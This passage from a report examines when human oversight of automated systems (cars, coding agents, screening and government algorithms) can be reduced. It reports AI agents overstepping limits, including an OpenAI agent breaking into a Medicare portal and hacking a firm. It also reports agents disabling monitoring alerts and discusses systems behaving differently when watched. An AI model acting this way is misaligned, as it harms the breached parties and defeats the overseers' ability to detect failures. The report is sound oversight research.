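Most scenario tests also take place in a simulator, so their value depends on how closely it matches reality. Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check and illustrate it with invented data. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. The developer wants to be 95% confident that the two estimates differ by no more than two percentage points, but these data support only 83% confidence. Doubling the simulated scenarios raises this to 91%. The simulator passes only after engineers improve it and its near-miss rate rises to 2.9%.

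The developer then runs 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and estimates a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.7% to 3.0%. This interval accounts only for chance variation within the simulation. Since the check allowed a difference of two percentage points, the real rate could be well outside the interval.

The check is even less informative for crashes. Five hundred road scenarios would normally include no crashes, and a simulator in which the car never crashed would match that result perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a small real sample can make an inaccurate simulator look good. They conclude that the developer also needs evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models and of the work that went into building it.

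### Random audits

People can also check a system's work afterwards. In a *random audit*, the developer picks recordings at random, and reviewers decide whether the system behaved correctly. Suppose a fleet has recorded a million scenarios, and reviewers find six hazardous failures in a random sample of 3,000. The estimated failure rate is 0.2%, or about 2,000 failures in the whole collection. With only six failures, the standard error is about 40% of the estimate.

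This estimate has no selection bias, because every recording had the same chance of review, whether or not anyone had noticed a problem. Reviewers can therefore find failures that no driver logged, but they may also miss some. If they overlook one in five, the estimate will be 20% too low on average. The developer can measure how often reviewers miss failures by adding recordings with known failures to the ones they review.

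Random audits become less useful as failures become rarer, for the same reason that test driving does. If reviewers find nothing wrong in 3,000 scenarios, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000, so there could still be 1,000 failures in the collection. Reviewers also spend most of their time on recordings in which nothing went wrong.

### Reviewing cases where two systems disagree

Reviewers can find more mistakes by looking where mistakes are likely. Some systems give an uncertainty estimate with each answer, and reviewers can start with the least certain answers. If a system doesn't, the developer can have a second system do the same task and send reviewers the answers on which the two disagree.

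*Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea with two image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The classifiers gave different top answers for 11,645 images, or 23.3% of the test set. The researchers calculated the effect of having a person correct every error among these images, and compared it with the effect of correcting every error among the same number of randomly chosen images.

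| | Top answer wrong | Correct label not among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Main system alone | 25.2% | 8.0% |
| With review of random images | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| With review of disagreements | 10.7% | 2.8% |

Reviewing disagreements between the two classifiers removed more than twice as many errors as reviewing random images. Both classifiers are long outdated. No people reviewed the images, and the researchers assumed that reviewers would always be right, so the real improvement would be smaller.

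Fridman and colleagues also compared the steering of Tesla's Autopilot with that of a second program, and reported that disagreement between them predicted disengagements with 90.4% accuracy. But they measured this on equal numbers of moments with and without a disengagement. Six-second windows around the 6,500 disengagements in their data would fill less than 3% of the 420 hours of driving. If this method missed about 10% of disengagements and gave false warnings at about 10% of other moments, roughly four out of five of its warnings in normal driving would be false.

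### Why selected cases cannot give the overall failure rate

In the ImageNet experiment, the main system's top answer was wrong for 62.4% of the images on which the two systems disagreed, compared with 25.2% of all images. Using the disagreements alone to estimate the overall error rate would give too high a figure, because reviewers would see mostly hard images. Assuming that the main system was right whenever the two agreed would lower the estimate to 14.5%, which is too low because it leaves out the mistakes on those images.

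The remaining mistakes, about 42% of the main system's errors, were on images where both systems gave the same wrong answer. A reviewer who checks only disagreements would not find them. Two systems trained on similar data may well share many weaknesses, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

A random audit of the other images would solve the problem. If reviewers checked 400 of the images on which the systems agreed, they would find about 56 errors, or 14%. The developer could then combine the two groups according to their share of the whole collection:

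0.233 × 62.4% + 0.767 × 14% ≈ 25%.

This is the same weighting as in importance sampling. It works well here because errors are common. If two driving systems agreed in 99.9% of scenarios and rarely made the same mistake, reviewers would need a very large random sample to estimate how often they shared a mistake.

### Measuring the failure rate or finding faults

The methods differ in whether they estimate a failure rate or mainly help engineers find faults to fix.

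| Method | Main use | What an estimate of the failure rate requires |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from near misses | Estimating the crash rate | The pattern continues down to a crash, and crashes have the same causes as near misses |
| Difficult scenarios without weights | Finding faults | The frequency of each scenario in real use, and tests of ordinary scenarios |
| Difficult scenarios with weights | Estimating the failure rate | A complete list, correct weights and a realistic simulator or track |
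| Random audit | Estimating the failure rate | Reviewers who recognise failures, and a sample large enough for the required rate |
| Review of uncertain or disputed cases | Finding faults | A random audit of the remaining cases |

A random audit needs the fewest assumptions, but it can't establish an extremely low failure rate with a practical sample size. Extrapolation and weighted scenarios can produce much lower estimates from the same amount of work if their assumptions hold. An assessor using conservative Bayesian inference could treat such an estimate as support for prior confidence, but would have to reduce that confidence to account for any doubt about the assumptions.

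If reviewers can check 10,000 recordings, a developer might have them examine 7,000 disagreements and 3,000 recordings chosen at random. The disagreements will probably lead to most of the repairs, while the random sample gives an estimate of the failure rate before the repairs. Afterward, the developer needs a new random sample to tell whether the rate has fallen.

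## Does the argument hold for AI agents and automated decisions?

The calculations so far rely on three features of driving. People notice a serious crash at once. A safety driver can recognise danger, because they know how to drive and can see the road. And one mile is roughly comparable with the next, so an assessor can add miles together. These are only approximately true of cars, and much less true of many other systems. If failures stay hidden, people will discover hardly any of those the monitor misses. If the monitor can't recognise danger, the catch probability is low however attentive they are. And if the units of operation aren't comparable, the exposure N no longer measures how thoroughly use has tested the system.

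### Frequent help and rare breaches

An *AI agent* is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks on a computer, for example by running commands, editing files or visiting websites. Agents still need a lot of help with long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which studied how the company's own researchers use agents, reports that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. At that rate, a thousand such tasks would include more than 500 with an intervention, whereas a car that has one hazardous failure every 100,000 miles would have to drive 50 million miles to have 500 of them.

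These interventions are good evidence of how well agents do the work, but many probably helped the agent without preventing an incident, as when a researcher tells it to try a different method. The figure also leaves out failed tasks and those whose outcome OpenAI could not determine. A task could still count as a success if the agent finished its work but also copied a confidential file to the wrong place and nobody noticed.

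Agents' tasks are also harder to add up than miles. OpenAI groups them by how long a person would need, which is a sensible way to measure difficulty but doesn't measure danger. An agent might spend a day reformatting tables with no chance of hurting anyone, or delete a customer database with one command. Suppose an agent has run a million commands without a serious breach, but only 100 of them could have caused one. Only those 100 count as exposure, so the rule of three puts the upper bound on the chance of a serious breach at 3% per risky command, instead of three in a million.

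People can also give each agent less attention than a safety driver gives a car. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Even if the researchers had done nothing but watch agents, each agent would have had someone's full attention less than a third of the time.

### Do people read what they approve?

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default for permission before running a command or changing a file. Its users were like the bank clerk who must release every payment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention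 to what they approve.

A 97% approval rate does not prove this, because a careful reader would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research firm. It told them that it was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests.

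Anthropic also gave the same commands to a *classifier*, a program that sorts inputs into categories. This one blocks actions it rates as dangerous. Anthropic's published totals imply this breakdown.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone caught 89% of the commands, and adding the testers would have raised this only to 89.6%. The testers refused six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If the testers and the classifier had erred independently, the testers would have refused about 16. The two tended to miss the same commands, so a developer who adds human review after an automatic filter can't assume that the reviewer will catch the usual share of what gets through.

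The testers had nothing at risk, and people protecting their own company's data may well read more carefully. Anthropic also published these results to support a change to its product. But if users really caught a share of dangerous commands close to 13.6%, a lack of refusals would be weak evidence that such commands are rare. At that rate, if nobody noticed the dangerous commands that users approved, 1,000 commands without a refusal would be compatible with 22 dangerous ones per 1,000, compared with three if users caught everything.

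Experienced users of AI agents are more likely than new users to stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The technology site The Decoder treated the difference in interruptions as small, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

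These users seem to have moved from deciding on each request, like the clerk, to stepping in only when something looks wrong, like the ship's officer. Part of the increase in interruptions may replace refusals, since users who no longer receive requests can object only by interrupting. Like a disengagement rate, the interruption rate counts both caught errors and unnecessary interventions, so it can't show whether experienced users supervise better.

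In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on several of its plans. It had also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This difference supports the seeded test, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because users had chosen their own settings, a language model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not a random sample.

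### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It got the server to carry out instructions without a password, read parts of internal files, and created a small test file. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

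OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister described the impact as relatively minor in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent had still accessed a government server without authorisation. OpenAI learned of the breach only in August, and its security team had documented it by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, and staff first saw the email the next day. The Australian government's own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

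This was therefore a silent failure until August. An assessor examining the agent's record at the end of July would have counted no breach of the portal, and every further run without an alarm would have seemed to confirm that the agent was safe.

Someone watching the agent might not have recognised the danger. According to the timeline, it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another public body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. That could count as a near miss, but the deputy prime minister said in September that the agent's contacts with the institute's website and two others appeared entirely normal. A safety driver can see that a car is heading for a pedestrian, but someone monitoring this agent would have needed to know which data it was allowed to request and which of its requests the server should have refused.

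Agents have an advantage over cars, because a developer can record everything they do and search the records later. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of past runs. But a search finds only the kinds of failure that reviewers look for, and someone needs a reason to start it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI was reviewing past incidents because its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, an American technology firm. Unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* say OpenAI had been slow to notice that attack too.

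In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. It rated two of them critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). An early count of a given month's breaches may therefore be far too low.

### Counting missed cancers two years later

In breast screening, doctors can count many silent failures if they wait. A cancer that readers miss on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) may grow until it causes symptoms and a doctor diagnoses it. An *interval cancer* is a cancer diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening.

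The Swedish MASAI trial used these cancers to test whether software could replace part of the human checking. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software estimated the risk of cancer, assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists based on that risk, and marked suspicious areas for them. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, this reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

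The table combines the university's counts with rates from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | Software with one or two readers | Two readers without software |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
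| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that the interval cancer rate with the software could be at most 20% higher than without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the software passed because even the upper end of the interval was within the limit. But the interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, describes the 12% fall as nonsignificant. The trial included about 106,000 women, but the precision of this result depends on only 175 interval cancers.

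The number of interval cancers is also an imperfect measure of readers' mistakes. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had two radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers. In 60.6% of cases the cancer was not visible on the earlier image, and in 26.3% the signs were too subtle to count as a miss. Readers had clearly missed or misread the other 13.1%. Even this share may be too high, because the radiologists knew that every woman had later developed cancer.

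If MASAI's interval cancers had the same mix, only about 11 of the 82 and 12 of the 93 would be clear misses, which is far too few to compare the two groups precisely. The count also leaves out cancers that readers overlooked but that caused no symptoms before the next screening.

Evidence from screening still supports the argument for human backup much better than evidence from AI agents does. Radiologists know what they are looking for, the examinations are similar, and random assignment makes the groups comparable. MASAI also measured what happened when people did less checking, instead of inferring it from a record of full supervision. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports removing the second reader from many images, but not both readers.

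The main disadvantage is the delay. The interval cancer results appeared in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined the trial. A developer who updates a system every few months would be using a different version by then. Lång and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale, because an improved version of the software they tested was available by the time they published.

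### When the reviewer doesn't know the right answer

Public authorities use software to help decide who should receive a benefit, which families to investigate, or whether to release a defendant before trial. None of the three features of driving applies well to these decisions. Someone wrongly refused a benefit may not know it was a mistake. A judge who detains a defendant on the software's recommendation will never learn whether that person would have returned to court. Cases also differ greatly, and a low overall error rate can hide a high one for a particular group.

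Suppose an authority makes 100,000 decisions with the help of software, and 2,000 of the software's recommendations are wrong. Caseworkers catch 10% of the errors, or 200. One in 20 of the other 1,800 leads to a successful appeal, revealing another 90. The authority knows of 290 errors and might report an error rate of 0.29%, when the true rate is 2%. Most of the remaining 1,710 errors will never appear in its records, even though a person reviewed every decision.

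In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. Research suggests that people judge the quality of algorithmic advice poorly, often following bad advice and overriding good advice. He also argues that requiring oversight lends false legitimacy to the software. An authority can adopt an unreliable or controversial system on the grounds that a person will check its decisions, then blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would require the authority to show that the proposed oversight works before adopting the system.

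The best evidence that human review can correct errors comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a computer-generated risk score when deciding which reports to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a period when a technical fault caused the system to miscalculate some of its inputs and display wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

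The fault worked like an accidental seeded test, because the researchers could later work out what the scores should have been. It was better than Anthropic's test in one respect, since the staff were handling real cases and didn't know they would be studied. But the researchers counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the software should have calculated, whether or not it was wrong about the child.

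The staff also had their own information, including what the caller had told them, which could conflict with a miscalculated score. If the software had learned from biased records and scored every poor family too high, they might not notice. The study is good evidence against the view that reviewers accept whatever a computer recommends. It doesn't refute Green's main argument, because it concerns one kind of error in one office, and he asks authorities to produce this sort of evidence before relying on human review.

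### If the system behaves differently when watched

A system's supervised record can be used to estimate how safe it would be alone only if its failure rate is the same whether or not anyone is watching. If observation changes the rate, the record measures only the rate under supervision, and collecting more supervised data won't reveal the unsupervised rate.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 70% chance that a system is safe, a 20% chance that it is always unsafe, and a 10% chance that it is safe only while someone is watching. A long supervised record with no failures practically rules out the possibility that the system is always unsafe. Such a record is equally likely under the other two possibilities, so their odds stay at seven to one. The assessor should now be 87.5% sure that the system is safe and put the chance that it is safe only when watched at 12.5%. More supervised runs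 without a failure won't change these numbers.

This can happen even if the system has no intention to deceive. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the laboratory emissions test and ran the full emission controls only during it. The monitor's presence can also change the conditions the system works under. An agent that receives a reply after every few steps has more information than one working alone, so it may make fewer mistakes.

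One remedy is to keep the system from detecting when someone is watching. Random audits do this because reviewers choose which runs to check only after the runs are over, but the audits can't prevent harm. The developer could run the system on isolated computers, where failures matter less, but the system can detect the isolation and might behave differently.

A developer can also give the system the same tasks with and without signs that someone is watching. If an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 60 of 3,000 watched runs and 120 of 3,000 unwatched ones, the difference is far too large to be chance. For severe breaches, both counts would probably be zero. By the rule of three, the rate in unwatched runs could still be as high as one in 1,000, even if the system never caused a breach while watched. As with near misses, common failures are a guide to rare ones only if they have similar causes.

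The system might also interfere with the monitoring. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that OpenAI is assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. If a system disabled alerts when it was about to fail, seeded tests would overestimate the catch probability, because the alerts would stay on during an artificial failure.

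## When should the human backup be removed?

A developer might keep a human monitor because the monitor prevents harm and because the record of what the monitor catches provides information about the system. Both benefits usually shrink as the system improves, but at different rates, so one can disappear while the other remains.

### What an hour of supervision is worth

Suppose a car averages 25 mph and each hazardous failure would cause an incident costing $10 million. If the car fails once in 10 million miles, or once every 400,000 hours, a monitor who catches every failure prevents $25 of expected harm an hour. If it fails once in 100 million miles, the figure is $2.50. At a cost of $30 an hour, this monitor is worth the money until the car averages more than about 8.3 million miles between failures. A monitor who catches half the failures prevents half as much harm, so the threshold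 drops to about 4.2 million miles.

The table also gives the average time between catches for a perfect monitor. The failures in the last row are frequent but trivial, such as scraping a kerb.

| Failure rate | Cost of each incident | Harm prevented per hour | Hours between catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in 10,000 miles | $10 million | $25,000 | 400 |
| one in a million miles | $10 million | $250 | 40,000 |
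| one in 10 million miles | $10 million | $25 | 400,000 |
| one in 100 million miles | $10 million | $2.50 | 4 million |
| one in 1,000 miles | $100 | $2.50 | 40 |

At one failure in a million miles, a monitor working full time catches a failure only once in 20 years. The developer learns almost nothing from such rare catches, but should keep the monitor, who prevents $250 of harm an hour on average. When the failures are scraped kerbs, the monitor costs far more than the harm they prevent, but gives the engineers a new example every week. A developer might keep monitors in a few cars for that information, but not in all of them.

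These calculations use a failure rate that the developer doesn't know. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that the car fails once in 100 million miles, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it fails once in a million. A perfect monitor then prevents about $27 of expected harm an hour, and over 90% of that comes from the unlikely bad case. About 2.4 million miles without a failure would reduce the chance of the bad case to 1% and the monitor's value to about $5 an hour. An overconfident developer will therefore remove the monitor too early, even if it uses the right wage and cost per incident.

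The comparison also leaves out who benefits and who bears the risk. The company saves the wage, while other road users bear much of the added risk. But removing test drivers also spares them risks such as injuries from sudden braking.

A monitor can also lose value because it misses too much, but that doesn't show that the system is safe. In Anthropic's test, for example, an automatic classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Removing a poor monitor makes sense if a better one replaces it. Otherwise the developer needs to improve the supervision.

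### California's minimum mileage

California regulates the stages by which a manufacturer may remove the safety driver from its autonomous vehicles. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 and summarises them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A manufacturer must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to run a commercial service. Each testing stage requires 50,000 miles of driving, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, describes California as the only state that will require a specific number of test miles.

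The minimum is a number of miles driven, whether or not failures occur. If a manufacturer completed those miles without a failure, the rule of three would support the following claims with 95% confidence.

| Clean record | Miles | Highest failure rate compatible with it |
|---|---|---|
| One testing stage, car | 50,000 | one in 17,000 miles |
| Both stages, car | 100,000 | one in 33,000 miles |
| One testing stage, heavy truck | 500,000 | one in 167,000 miles |
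| Both stages, heavy truck | 1 million | one in 333,000 miles |

These bounds are weak. According to Waymo, vehicles in the United States are involved in about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, or one every 300,000 miles. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have about a 19% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash. The bound on deaths would be thousands of times the human rate. Kalra and Paddock's imaginary 100-car fleet would cover 50,000 miles in 20 hours.

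Supervised testing proves even less about how the car would drive without a human unless the log includes the failures that the driver caught. California's new rules improve on disengagement counts, which depend heavily on how cautious the drivers are. The DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires applicants for a driverless permit to report collisions, hard braking and failures that stopped the system from driving reliably. It is less clear whether the last category covers a car that works normally but misjudges where a pedestrian is going.

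The minimum mileage can therefore screen out very unsafe cars, but the DMV has to rely mainly on the safety case, which the manufacturer must also submit. The safety case must show that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of death or injury, but the rules do not define unreasonable risk, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out. The DMV may consult outside experts, but a manufacturer cannot tell from the rules how safe its car must be to operate without a human driver.

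### Europe requires oversight, but no measured catch rate

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in decisions about public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The oversight must match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

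The Act requires providers to test their systems against its requirements and to assess the oversight measures in their technical documentation, but it doesn't set a minimum catch probability or require seeded tests. A provider could document a stop button and a warning about over-reliance without measuring how often reviewers notice a mistake. Ben Green criticizes policies on government algorithms for requiring human review without requiring proof that it works, and his criticism therefore applies to the Act too.

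Article 14 also has no equivalent of California's stages. It requires oversight measures to fit the risk but doesn't specify what evidence would allow a provider to reduce oversight. It mostly doesn't apply to cars because separate vehicle-approval laws cover them.

The requirement does not apply yet because amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

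### Tesla before and after it removed the monitors

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in each car to monitor it. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, reports nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November. That is one every 56,000 miles, but with so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from one per 29,000 miles to one per 121,000.

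Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. In July, the company claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The rule of three gives an upper bound of one notable incident per 127,000 miles.

These numbers do not show that the cars became safer when the monitors left. The nine crashes come from reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, and include minor ones such as hitting an object in a car park. "Notable" is Tesla's own term, and the 500,000 miles are an estimate.

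Later federal data allow a fairer comparison. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 crashes of driverless Tesla robotaxis up to the end of September. Three happened each month from May to July, so at least six preceded the July claim, and Tesla evidently did not consider them notable. For the supervised cars, Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* reports an estimate by Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, of 14 crashes, including the earlier nine, in about 800,000 miles by mid-January.

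| Tesla robotaxis | Miles | Reported crashes | Miles per crash | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, to mid-January 2026 | about 800,000 | 14 | 57,000 | 34,000 to 105,000 |
| Without monitors, to September 2026 | nearly 2 million | 24 | 83,000 | 56,000 to 130,000 |

The driverless rate could be anywhere from about a third of the supervised rate to about 1.3 times the supervised rate. The data therefore give no sign that crashes became much more frequent without monitors, but they don't show that the monitors were useless. Tesla also changed its software and expanded to new cities, and a better car without a monitor can have the same crash rate as a worse car with one. To separate these effects, Tesla would have had to run the same software on the same streets with and without monitors.

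Motorhead emphasises that driverless crashes rose from three a month to nine in August and six in September, but the fleet was also driving much further. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that the fleet had passed one million unsupervised miles by 3 September, up from 380,000 in late July. September's six crashes happened over nearly a million miles, while August's nine happened over roughly 600,000 at most. The numbers are too small to show that the crash rate per mile fell, but they don't support a claim that it rose.

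Most of these crashes were also slow. In 43 federal reports on Tesla's robotaxis, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph, according to Electrek's analysis in UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026). A crash rate based mostly on such events is weak evidence of how often the cars would seriously injure someone. Early reports can also understate the harm. Dagens notes that Tesla first described one crash in July 2025 as property damage only, then revised the report in December to add that someone had gone to hospital.

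By 18 October, Tesla was reporting that its robotaxis had driven 3.1 million driverless miles without injuring anyone, setting off an airbag or hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how many such incidents human drivers would have had over the same distance, which show how much evidence of safety each zero provides.

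| Outcome | Expected from human drivers, according to Tesla | Chance of zero at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with injuries | 9.1 | 1 in 9,000 |
| Crashes that set off airbags | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |
| Crashes with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.52 | 59% |

If the comparisons were fair, the first zero would be strong evidence and the last would be almost none. But Tesla's injury count includes only crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact, so it leaves out one in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and the SUV's occupant went to hospital. This may be reasonable for assessing fault, but the human figure would have to exclude the same kinds of crash. Outsiders also need to know which miles a company counts. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not make clear whether the 10 million autonomous miles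 it announced in December included supervised driving.

### Waymo's record came after the decision

Waymo's driverless record was at first tiny compared with its supervised one. In *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023), Waymo reported two collisions of the kind people would normally report to the police. At the national rate, human-driven vehicles would be involved in about 3.3 such crashes over a million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had more than a one-in-three chance of two or fewer crashes, so the first million driverless miles could not show that the cars were safer.

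The record is now far longer, with Waymo reporting 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with police records for human drivers in those areas, and weights the human figures towards the streets where its cars drive most. The counts in the table follow from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals are approximate and do not include uncertainty in the human rates.

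| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag set off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These differences are much too large to be chance. The result for serious injuries rests on only three Waymo crashes, but even the lower bound of its interval is an 85% reduction. The intervals don't account for errors in the comparison itself. Waymo produced the analysis, although journals have reviewed its methods and other researchers can download the data. The company increased the human figure for all injuries because people don't report every crash, but it didn't do so for serious injuries or airbags, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on those two measures. It could not adjust for the time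 of day, and the human figures exclude freeways. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped.

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to judge deaths separately. At the national rate used by Kalra and Paddock, human drivers would have about three deaths over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have one death or none about a fifth of the time, so even a very low count would not establish that Waymo's cars kill fewer people. The company has also simulated how its cars would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The simulated cars avoided every crash when they replaced the vehicle that started it, and 82% when they replaced the other vehicle. This supports the claim that the cars would kill fewer people, but it depends on the accuracy of Waymo's simulation.

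Waymo built up nearly all of its driverless record after removing its drivers, so that record could not have justified removing them. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a system is ready and crash data to check the decision afterwards. The favourable results are good evidence that Waymo judged its cars correctly, but much weaker evidence that another company's safety case would be reliable, because that company may have different cars and weaker tests.

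Removing the driver also made the record easier to interpret. The crash rate now directly measures how well the automation and its remote support perform, so an assessor no longer has to estimate how likely a safety driver was to catch a failure. But the developer gained this information by giving up the driver's protection, and that trade is defensible only if there was already good reason to think the cars were safe.

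### Does waiting cost lives?

The argument for removing the human backup early is that human drivers also cause deaths, so if driverless cars are safer, every mile a person drives instead carries an avoidable risk. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had 55 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths than its cars did over the same distance. Waymo also cites a RAND study that modelled self-driving cars under several assumptions and found that introducing them when they were only marginally safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

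But that result assumes the cars are already at least slightly safer, which is what the developer is trying to find out. Suppose a car is either half as deadly as human drivers or twice as deadly. For every 100 million miles it takes over from people, it prevents about 0.55 deaths in the first case and adds about 1.09 in the second. Replacing human drivers then reduces expected deaths if the developer is more than two-thirds sure of the first case. Someone who cares only about expected deaths would therefore not wait for 95% confidence.

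The size of the fleet matters too. The imaginary 100-car fleet covers about 22 million miles a year. If the cars are half as deadly as people, keeping them off the road for a year leads to about 0.12 more deaths. For 10,000 cars, it leads to about 12. Delay therefore does little harm while a fleet is small, which is also when the developer knows least. Delaying a large fleet does more harm, but so does releasing one that is unsafe, since 10,000 cars twice as deadly as people would kill about 24 more people a year than human drivers would.

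A robotaxi with a human monitor can carry the same passengers as a driverless one, and a good monitor makes it safer. Supervision causes deaths only if it is so expensive that the company runs fewer cars and people drive those miles themselves. A company that wants to remove its monitors on the grounds that delay causes deaths should be able to show how many more miles its cars would drive without them.

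The strongest reason to keep the human backup longer is that some failures do not appear in crash data. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate further. If the allegation is true, crash data would have missed a serious hazard that an attentive monitor could have seen. Recordings could also reveal it, but only if someone checked the cars' speeds against the school-zone limits.

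Another month of supervision may be very valuable if the fleet is about to grow a hundredfold and the results could still change the decision about removing the backup. If the results could not change that decision and the monitors prevent little harm, keeping every monitor for another month is hard to justify.

### Help from a distance

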